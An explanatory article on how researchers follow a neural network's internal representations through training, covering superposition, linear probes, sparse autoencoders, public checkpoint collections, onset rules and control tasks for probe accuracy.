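# Probes, Sparse Autoencoders and Other Methods for Tracking a Neural Network's Internal Representations During Training

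## What it means to follow a representation through training

A neural network computes its output in stages, and the lists of numbers passed from one stage to the next are its internal representations of the input. Training changes the network's weights, so the same sentence produces different numbers early in training than at the end. To follow a representation through training, researchers save copies of the network along the way, run the same inputs through each copy, and compare the representations. They hope to learn when the network begins to represent a piece of information (such as that a word is a noun, or that a square on a game board is occupied), whether that representation forms abruptly or gradually, and whether it changes afterwards.

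### Layers, steps and checkpoints

Most of this work concerns language models. Text enters such a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's position receives a vector, which a stack of layers rewrites in turn. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of language models built for this kind of research. The smallest has 6 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, and the largest has 36 layers and hidden states of 5,120. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's best guess at the next token.

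The weights start out random. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an optimisation algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step. Researchers get the hidden states, which aren't saved in the checkpoint, by running text through the copy. They can therefore use a checkpoint years later to study questions nobody had in mind during training. If they run the same text through two checkpoints, any difference in the hidden states comes from the weights.

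### Concepts as directions

A hidden state of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Much of the field works on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that a hidden state lies further along the direction the more strongly the concept applies. The best-known evidence is old and comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the idea as a sum. If feature *i* has direction W*ᵢ* and is active with strength x*ᵢ*, the hidden state is

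h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The strengths can depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the step from strengths to vector has to be linear. We have good reason to expect networks to work like this, since each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, and one such multiplication is enough to pick out a direction. Information encoded nonlinearly would take several layers to recover.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of this assumption in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute. Even word-vector arithmetic is inconsistent. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than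 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is meaningful only when it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Research on training should also specify the checkpoint, because a concept with a clean direction at the end of training may not have had one halfway through.

### Three features in two dimensions

Following single neurons (single coordinates of the vector) instead of directions works badly, mainly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions.

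Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, A, B and C, as directions 120° apart. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is active, at strength 1, measuring the hidden state along A's direction correctly gives 1, but measuring it along B or C gives −0.5 instead of 0. Elhage and colleagues call such errors interference. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these errors because they are negative, so all three features are recovered exactly.

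If A and B are active together, each has a reading of 0.5, half its true strength. When all three features are active, their directions cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as when none is active. The scheme is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together.

Elhage and colleagues showed this effect of sparsity in small toy networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. Other set-ups produced triangles. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) restates the underlying counting argument that feature directions can all be perpendicular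 only if there are no more features than dimensions, and must otherwise overlap. The overlap can be slight in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the toy geometry carries over to large networks.

In the triangle example, the first neuron's activation is −0.5 for both B and C, so it isn't enough to distinguish them. A worse problem can arise during training. Suppose that between two checkpoints the whole triangle makes a quarter turn and the next layer's weights turn with it. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the first neuron's activation for A falls from 1 to 0. Someone following that neuron would wrongly report that the network had forgotten A.

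Such turns are possible in the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to, because its coordinates have no special status. Where a layer applies an operation like ReLU to each coordinate separately, there is some pressure for features to line up with neurons, though often they do not. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Pythia models. The single coordinate that best tracked apostrophes also carried other information at other strengths, while a direction found by the paper's algorithm responded only to apostrophes.

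### Four separate questions

"When did the network learn X?" runs together at least four questions, and most of the disagreements between methods come from answering different ones.

One question is whether information about an attribute is present in the network at all. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from hidden states while the network stays fixed. A good score means that the information can be recovered. The score needs a baseline, because probes can extract some information even from a network with random weights. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) therefore used probes on the untrained network at step 0 as its control.

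Another question is which direction the information lies along. A probe can separate the classes of a concept even when no single direction means the same thing everywhere. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) draws this distinction for image models. Over training, a probe's score and direction can change independently. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared runs of one model that differed in their random starting weights. The probes scored about equally well in all the runs, but the subspaces they picked out were more than 80° apart, where 90° would mean nothing in common. This is less surprising given that each run starts from its own arbitrary coordinates, but it means that a flat accuracy curve is no evidence that the representation has stopped moving.

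A probe may easily read a direction that later layers don't use. The standard way to test whether the model uses the information is ablation, which means removing the direction and seeing how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed an apostrophe feature, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's", which is what one would expect if the model relied on the feature.

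The last question is whether a person can say what the direction stands for. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from sample texts, then scored the description by how well a language model could use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. "Words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description. The network may still use a feature whose description scores low. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a protein-folding network, which might find a chemical structure that matters for its predictions but that no chemist yet understands.

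The four answers can change at different training steps, so a study that dates the "emergence" of a concept has dated a change in only one of them.

### Choosing first or naming later

The methods fall into two families. In the first, researchers choose an attribute, label examples of it, and train a probe at each checkpoint. They know what the resulting curve measures because they chose the attribute. But the method can't find anything that nobody thought to label, and it can mislead when the label is slightly off. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was *mine* or *yours*, from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. Anyone using only the black and white labels would have concluded that the network had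 only partly learned the board.

In the second family of methods, an algorithm finds the features and people name them afterwards. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each hidden state from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. It is an attempt to undo superposition, and it needs no labels. But fitting a separate dictionary at each checkpoint does not show which entries in one correspond to which entries in the next. The word "feature" also has more than one meaning in this work. Elhage and colleagues use it for something the network represents, while Cunningham and colleagues distinguish those unknown network features from the dictionary features meant to approximate them. Since researchers can inspect only the dictionary, "feature" in work with autoencoders nearly always means a dictionary entry, and whether that entry matches anything in the network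 remains to be shown.

### The public checkpoint collections

Few researchers outside the large laboratories can afford to train a big model just to study how it learns, so the research depends on a few public collections of training checkpoints.

Pythia is the standard model suite for this work. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on each of two versions of the same text collection. They released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, covering step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Within each version, all sizes saw the same data in the same order, so a researcher can look up which data a model had been trained on by any given checkpoint. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs, bringing the total to ten random seeds at each of five sizes.

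The seeds matter because a result from a single run may be a fluke. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made the same argument in *The MultiBERTs* for BERT, an older model that fills in masked words rather than continuing a text. They trained it 25 times and released 28 checkpoints from each of five runs, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and then one every 100,000 steps up to two million.

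OLMo is a more recent series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* gives its purpose as the science of language models. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens, over ten times Pythia's total. The checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) shows that the first training stage of a later 7-billion-parameter model, from OLMo 3, runs to step 1,413,814.

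BLOOM, a multilingual family of models with up to 176 billion parameters, has the sparsest checkpoints of the four. Its developer, the BigScience collaboration, published checkpoints of the largest model at intervals of 5,000 steps, but Biderman and colleagues found only eight checkpoints for the BLOOM model with the fewest. Some of the files may also be duplicates. In *Please, check the intermediate models you uploaded seriously!!!*, a user named ErikaaWang reported that the files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 of the 560-million-parameter model gave identical outputs. This is only one user's report, but it is easy to check, and a duplicated file would look on a graph like a representation that had stopped changing.

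### From steps to tokens

Step numbers are not comparable across collections because a step covers a different amount of text in each. A Pythia step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. By step 1,000, a Pythia model has trained on about 2.1 billion tokens and completed 0.7% of its 143,000 steps. A MultiBERTs step covers 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, or at most 131,072 tokens, one sixteenth of a Pythia step.

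| Pythia step | Tokens seen | Share of Pythia's training | MultiBERTs step at the same token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% | 16 |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% | 1,024 |
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.36% | 8,192 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% | 160,000 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% | beyond the end of the run |

The last column is only a rough guide, because BERT learns just from the masked tokens, at most 80 per sequence, whereas Pythia learns from nearly every token. For OLMo 2 1B, step 10,000 also corresponds to 21 billion tokens.

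### Why early checkpoints lie closer together

Much of what researchers want to see happens in the first percent or so of training. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed the MultiBERTs, whose first trained checkpoint is at step 20,000, probe performance on many of their language tasks had almost stopped improving by that step. They therefore retrained the models from the five sets of starting weights, saving 29 more checkpoints before step 20,000, and found that performance rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By token count, that range corresponds to Pythia steps 63 to 625, where Pythia has checkpoints at steps 64, 128, 256 and 512. It would have none there if checkpoints had been saved only every 1,000 steps.

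Ai2 later filled a similar gap. The main release of OLMo 2 1B had checkpoints 10,000 steps apart at the start, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* supplies one for every thousand steps over the first 37,000. These come from a second run that began from the same weights. Training on this hardware is not perfectly repeatable, so the new checkpoints only approximate the ones missing from the original run. Both sets include checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which allow a direct comparison.

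People who train their own models can choose when to save checkpoints. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) increases the gap between checkpoints linearly with the step number, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at step one million. This schedule produces 222 checkpoints, about 50 of them in the first 1% of training. Saving every 100 steps throughout would have produced 10,000.

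Checkpoint spacing also limits the precision of any claim about timing, since an onset can only be dated to the gap between two checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows directions for character traits through the training of two models with very different gaps. OLMo 3 7B has a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens. Apertus-8B has one about every 210 billion, so its first trained checkpoint comes after 70% as much training text as a Pythia model's whole run.

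## Probing for chosen attributes at successive checkpoints

Many claims about when language models learn grammar rest on graphs of a probe's accuracy against the training step.

### From labelled text to a curve

To probe for part of speech, for example, a researcher starts with sentences in which linguists have tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and splits them into training and test sentences. She loads the first checkpoint, runs all the sentences through it without changing its weights, and stores the hidden states from each layer. For each layer, she trains a new probe on the hidden states from the training sentences and counts how often it predicts the right tag in the test sentences. She then repeats these steps for each later checkpoint.

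Probing successive checkpoints takes many probes but little computing. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 16 layers at 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, or 592 probes for a single attribute. All the paper's main experiments together took about six hours on a laptop. Researchers can also skip checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, 12 of them from the first 1,000 steps.

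Researchers train a new probe at each checkpoint because the direction that encodes the information may change during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) distinguishes a *frozen* probe, which is fit once and reused, from a *refit* probe, which is fit again at every checkpoint. If a frozen probe's accuracy drops, the information may have vanished, or it may only have moved to a new direction, where a refit probe can still find it. The two probes gave different curves when Ravulapalli and Chadha followed models through post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

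The curve also depends on which hidden states the probe uses. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the hidden state of a word's last token, while Reblitz-Richardson averages the hidden states of the whole sentence. According to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, probes tend to do best on the middle layers, though other layers also carry syntactic information. Plotting whichever layer has the highest test score is misleading, because the highest of 16 noisy scores is probably inflated by chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their earlier plots for this reason, and instead either fix a middle layer or choose one using separate validation examples.

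A probe must be tested on passages that were not used to train it, since it could otherwise score well by recognising the passage. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which follows a probe at layer 24 through the training of OLMo 3 32B, therefore keeps all examples built from one passage on the same side of the train-test split.

### The formula and the loss

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It has a weight vector w and a constant b for each class, and it turns a hidden state h into a probability for each class c:

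P(c | h) = exp(w*c* · h + b*c*) / Σ*k* exp(w*k* · h + b*k*)

The product w*c* · h measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction w*c*, so the probe can use only information that lies along directions. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

Loss = −Σ*i* log P(c*i* | h*i*) + λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖w‖₂²

Here *i* runs over the labelled words and c*i* is the correct class of word *i*. The first term grows when the probe gives the correct class a low probability. The other two penalise large weights. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) use this loss in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* They explain that the λ₁ term favours probes that rely on a few coordinates, while the λ₂ term favours probes that spread their weight over many.

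For example, suppose the hidden state is (2, −1) and the classes are noun and verb. The noun class has weights (1, 0.5) and constant −0.5, while the verb class's weights and constant are all zero. The noun score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the verb score is 0, so the probability of a noun is e/(e + 1), or 0.73. The word adds 0.31 to the loss if it is a noun and 1.31 if it is a verb.

### How the threshold moves the onset

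To say *when* a model learned an attribute, researchers have to pick one training step on the curve as the onset. The table gives invented accuracies for two attributes, each with two classes.

| Step | 0 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Positive or negative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

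Different rules give these onsets:

| Onset rule | Noun or verb | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint at 0.60 or above | 64 | 512 |
| First checkpoint at 0.70 or above | 256 | 1,000 |
| First checkpoint at 0.80 or above | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First checkpoint at 0.85 or above | never | 2,000 |
| First checkpoint at 90% of the attribute's own best score | 512 | 2,000 |
| First of three successive checkpoints more than 0.05 above step 0 | 256 | 256 |

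With a threshold of 0.70, nouns and verbs count as learned first. With 0.80 the two attributes tie, and with 0.85 only the other attribute counts as learned. A fixed threshold works badly here because the curves start at different points and have different ceilings.

Measuring each score against the attribute's own best score accounts for differences in ceilings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Probing Across Time*, counting the steps a model needed to reach 90%, 95% or 97% of its best result. The rule fails when the score never rises above its starting value. In one of their tests, the model had to choose a word such as "never" or "always" to complete "A chicken … has horns". The model scored best before any training, so the rule would put the onset at step 0.

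Measuring from step 0 accounts for the starting points. Requiring three successive checkpoints protects against a single lucky score, such as the 0.64 at step 64, which the next checkpoint does not repeat. But this rule picks up the first small rise, when the probe may still be wrong about four times in ten. An onset therefore means little without the rule used to find it, and the whole curve is better evidence.

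### ALBERT

Saphra and Lopez (2019) had already tracked a recurrent network, an older design, during training and found that it encoded parts of speech before topics, according to Müller-Eberstein and colleagues. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, then probed ALBERT, a version of BERT in which all layers share the same weights. They wanted to store 1,000 checkpoints, and sharing weights keeps each one small. They trained the model themselves for a million steps on 16 GB of English text, which took eight days on one processor and cost about $700.

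They trained linear probes for four attributes. Two were syntactic: part of speech, and the type of phrase a group of words forms. They counted the other two as semantic: coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic roles (who did what to whom). The part-of-speech probe had 48 classes and about 38,000 weights, compared with 12 million in ALBERT. They scored the probes by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

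At layer 8 of 12, all four scores rose together. The two syntactic scores rose steeply for the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. The semantic role score peaked at around step 150,000 and fell slightly over the remaining 850,000. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the layer had lost some of the information while the model kept improving at its training task. Layers near the output started out worse than those near the input, overtook them, and then declined.

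They also tested the model without a probe. It learned to fill in masked determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, then nouns and names, roughly in order of how common the words are. Its knowledge of facts fluctuated. For example, it correctly completed "Hamburg airport is named after …" at step 200,000, but not at steps 100,000, 500,000 or one million.

### RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues asked whether a model learns different kinds of knowledge at different times. They trained a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, for a million steps on 205 GB of text and saved about 62 checkpoints. For linguistic attributes, they trained linear probes on a weighted sum of all the layers. They had also tried probes with a hidden layer, but these scored so well on the untrained model that they couldn't show any learning.

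The linguistic probes together reached 97% of their best score within the first 20% of training (200,000 steps). RoBERTa's batches were half the size of ALBERT's, so by then it had seen as many text sequences (though perhaps not of the same length) as ALBERT had by step 100,000, when ALBERT's syntactic scores stopped improving. On most tests of facts and common sense, RoBERTa took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It never learned many of the reasoning tests. For example, it did no better than chance at choosing which of two objects is usually larger.

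Liu and colleagues used trained probes to measure grammar, but they tested facts, common sense and reasoning by the model's own answers. A probe might detect knowledge earlier than those answers would show it. But they also tested grammar through the model's preferences, checking whether it scored "Aaron broke the unicycle" above "Aaron broken the unicycle". The model reached the 97% mark on those tests at 36% of training. Grammar still came before most facts, although the gap was smaller than the probes alone suggested.

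The order also held when they trained new models on Wikipedia, news or stories alone. The choice of text had the largest effect on factual knowledge, which a model trained on stories learned very slowly. Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 GB made little difference to any kind of knowledge, but a larger mixture of all three sources helped with every kind.

### Did syntax come before semantics?

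Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, compared syntax and semantics more directly. They trained RoBERTa on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and probed it during the first 200 passes through the text (the best checkpoint came at around 450 passes). Scores for parts of speech, phrases and sentence structure peaked within 30 to 60 passes, while scores for named entities and semantic roles continued to improve. They concluded that models learn simpler linguistic structure first, whereas Chiang and colleagues had concluded that ALBERT learned syntax and semantics at the same time.

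Both groups took their labels for part of speech, phrases and semantic roles from the same annotated collection, OntoNotes, so the labels don't explain the disagreement. It arises partly because Chiang and colleagues describe how the scores rose, while Nikoulina and colleagues describe when they stopped rising. A model can begin to learn two things together and finish learning one sooner. ALBERT's syntactic scores also levelled off before its semantic-role score did, at around step 100,000 compared with 150,000.

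The groups' results differ on semantic roles, where probe scores later slipped in ALBERT but kept improving in RoBERTa. One possible reason is that the groups used different probes. Chiang and colleagues probed a single layer of ALBERT, and they say the original version of their probes could combine all layers. Nikoulina and colleagues used that original suite on RoBERTa. If their probes combined layers, information that moved from one layer to another would have lowered the ALBERT score but not the RoBERTa score.

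ALBERT's shared weights are another possible cause, since no layer can specialise without changing all the others. But Chiang and colleagues also probed BERT and ELECTRA, which don't share weights in this way, and their scores levelled off or slipped too. The amount of text also differed, and neither group varied it while keeping the probes the same, so the cause is still unknown.

Later results suggest that "syntax before semantics" is too coarse. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed the MultiBERTs for nine attributes, scores for part of speech and topic both passed 90% of their final values within about 10,000 steps. Scores for grammatical dependencies, which are syntactic, took until about 100,000. Within a single attribute, scores for small closed groups such as pronouns and determiners levelled off early, while scores for nouns and for the names of people and organisations kept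 rising. Nouns and names include many more words, and new ones keep appearing in the training data.

### Measuring the angle between probes

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also used the probes to track where the information lies. A linear probe for an attribute with *c* classes has *c* weight vectors, which together span a subspace of the hidden-state space. If this subspace changes between checkpoints, the information has moved.

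They compare two probes, A and B, by what they call principal subspace angles. They replace each probe's weight vectors with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, and put these in the columns of matrices Q*A* and Q*B*. The angles are then

angle*i* = arccos(σ*i*), where the σ*i* are the singular values of Q*A*ᵀQ*B*.

In three dimensions, suppose probe A spans the floor of a room (the x and y axes) and probe B spans a wall (the x and z axes). The product Q*A*ᵀQ*B* has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and singular values 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°. The floor and the wall share one direction, the line where they meet, and are otherwise perpendicular. Doubling the length of a probe's weight vectors, or choosing other vectors that span the same wall, does not change the angles.

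They fitted probes to 290 checkpoints (58 from each of five runs) and measured the angles between successive checkpoints' subspaces. The subspaces moved a great deal in the first 100 steps, then less until about step 1,000. From then until step 10,000, when accuracy rose most steeply, they moved by around 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, the angles had fallen to between 5° and 20°. The late checkpoints are 100,000 steps apart and the early ones far closer together, so movement per step slowed much more than the angles fell.

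Part of each angle may come from fitting the probes, since two probes trained on the same checkpoint may not agree exactly. The angles are small at the end of training, so this error must also be small there, but it could be larger early on, when the information is weaker.

The second measure, codelength, asks how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the probe, then whatever corrections its predictions need:

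L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y | x)] + KL(β‖γ)

The first term is the length of the corrections, where p(y | x) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The second is the length of the probe's description, measured by how far the distribution of its weights, β, departs from a simple default, γ. A shorter code means that the hidden states organise the information more consistently. The code for part of speech kept getting shorter after step 10,000, although F1 had stopped rising.

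The information also moved between layers during training. Each probe learned a weight for every layer, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used these weights to calculate an average depth for each attribute. Between steps 100 and 1,000, all nine attributes were easiest to read in the lower half of the model. They moved upwards together until about step 10,000 and then separated, with topic settling in lower layers and sentiment in higher ones. If the probes had been fixed at one layer, some of this movement would have looked like learning or forgetting.

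### Larger models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models with billions of parameters also encode word-level grammar early in training. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B for inflection, meaning grammatical forms such as plural or past tense. Accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly after that.

Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict each word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy was highest early in training and tended to fall later. They interpret the fall as a trade-off in which the model's representations lose some of the word's identity but become more useful for predicting what comes next. Identical probes trained on random labels as a control did nearly as well on the finished models, so much of the accuracy for base forms probably comes from the probes memorising words. A fall in probe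 accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting worse at language.

Reblitz-Richardson tested how much the onset depends on the labelled dataset. The probes had to distinguish the two sentences in each pair, and the onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all layers, reached 0.70. The last column gives the score of a simple classifier whose only input is which words occur.

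| Attribute | Example of the difference | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | lied "to protect" / "to humiliate" | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Grammatical correctness | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

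The onsets follow the last column exactly, with earlier onsets where the sentences are easier to separate by their words, so syntax coming last here may not contradict the earlier order. The grammar probe also used an average over the whole sentence, which is a poor way to detect two swapped words. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the ceiling of 0.77 may be a limit of the probe rather than the model. The onset for moral meaning is also imprecise, since four random divisions of the same 200 pairs into training and test sets put it at 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps.

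A better test for moral meaning was to train the probe on three types of sentence and test it on a fourth that shared almost none of the words that indicated the label. Accuracy rose from 0.55 at the start to 0.67 at step 2,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000, while the words-only classifier reached only 0.60 even for the finished model. This is good evidence that the model had learned to combine the words, and it dates that learning earlier than the onset in the table.

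Accuracy for morally loaded words was flat from step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson looked for continuing change by adding random noise to the hidden states until the probe failed. The amount of noise the probe could withstand fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of the fall came from changes in the overall size of the hidden states, not from the representation becoming more fragile. After a correction for size, the values were 13.8 and 15.0, so the representation of this attribute may have changed little after accuracy levelled off.

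Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a model's tracking of facts given only in the prompt does develop slowly. Each of their prompts lists several invented pairings of a name with a task, adds distracting text and then asks for one name's task. The pairings change every time, so the model can't have learned them in training and must rely on the prompt. With six pairings, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.167.

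In Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, probe accuracy did not rise reliably and ended near chance. At 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, it rose during training and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. Among prompts that the 1.4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly, the probe identified the right task in 23% of cases at steps 1,000 and 8,000, 51% at step 32,000 and 83% at the end of training. Most of this increase came long after the period when grammar scores rose and leveled off in earlier studies, and studies of models the size of ALBERT or RoBERTa might have missed it.

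The evidence from a second model family, OLMo 2, is weaker. Accuracy also rose in the 1B and 13B models, but Ravulapalli and Chadha did not publish the code behind those probes, so nobody can check how they chose the layers. They found no trend across six checkpoints of the 7B model. They left out Pythia 2.8B because some of its checkpoints contained duplicate weights, the same kind of fault that a user reported for BLOOM.

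## What a rise in probe accuracy shows

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on those examples as well as on the network. A linear probe can tag parts of speech with 96% accuracy using the output of untrained layers. When accuracy rises between two checkpoints, the network may have learned some grammar, or it may only have made the words easier to recognise. Researchers need controls to tell these cases apart.

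### Looking up words

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) notes that a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without any information about its role in the sentence. The probe only has to identify the word from its hidden state and to have been trained on examples of it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in this way. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual 45. If "walk" happens to get the adjective tag, then every "walk" in the training and test sentences counts as an adjective. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang train one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on the random ones, and subtract:

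Selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points are therefore poor evidence that it found more grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Chiang and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using linear probes on ALBERT.

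A low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe relied on memory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as leaving the question open. The control can also separate networks that accuracy can't, as these results for linear probes show:

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
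| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained layer. But individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe must be using something the network learned. Nearly all of the gain in selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on random tags, comes from lower accuracy on the random tags. Selectivity can therefore rise during training while accuracy on the real tags stays flat, so anyone plotting it should also plot both accuracies.

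Word recognition also changes during training. Chiang and colleagues tested how well ALBERT could reproduce the unmasked words of its input from its final hidden states. It learned to reproduce words in much the same order as it learned to fill in masked ones, but faster. They used the model's own output layer, which was still being trained, so a new probe might have recognised the words earlier. A part-of-speech score that rises over the same period could still partly reflect better word recognition, which is a good reason to repeat the control task at every checkpoint.

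Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise the control task because its ideal solution is a look-up table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language includes having memorised its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the score on random tags comes only from the probe. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, reached 74.48% on random tags, although another test in the paper had indicated that the method was unusually selective. The network also contributes to the control score by making words recognisable. The control is thus more useful for estimating how much accuracy look-up could produce at a given checkpoint than for choosing the best probe.

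### Words alone, new words and shuffled labels

A more direct test is to train a classifier on the words without the network. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that don't depend on context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits without the word, 0.39 bits given its fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's hidden state, so fastText removed 89% of the uncertainty and BERT removed 94%. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested.

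Context matters more for dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word (subject or object, for example). In English, uncertainty about the label fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and to 0.45 with BERT. Part of speech is therefore a poor attribute for finding when a model learns to use context, since most of the probe's score could come from the words alone. The words-only score doesn't depend on the checkpoint, so a researcher can plot it as a horizontal line. Only scores above that line are evidence of anything beyond word identity.

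Another control is to test the probe on words that do not appear in its training examples. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can memorise only the words in its training examples, so this split prevents it from succeeding by look-up. Related forms should be kept in the same set, because if "walked" is in the training set and "walks" is in the test set, the probe may get the answer from the shared stem. A probe that passes this test may still rely on similarities between word vectors, so the words-only classifier should be trained and tested on the same split.

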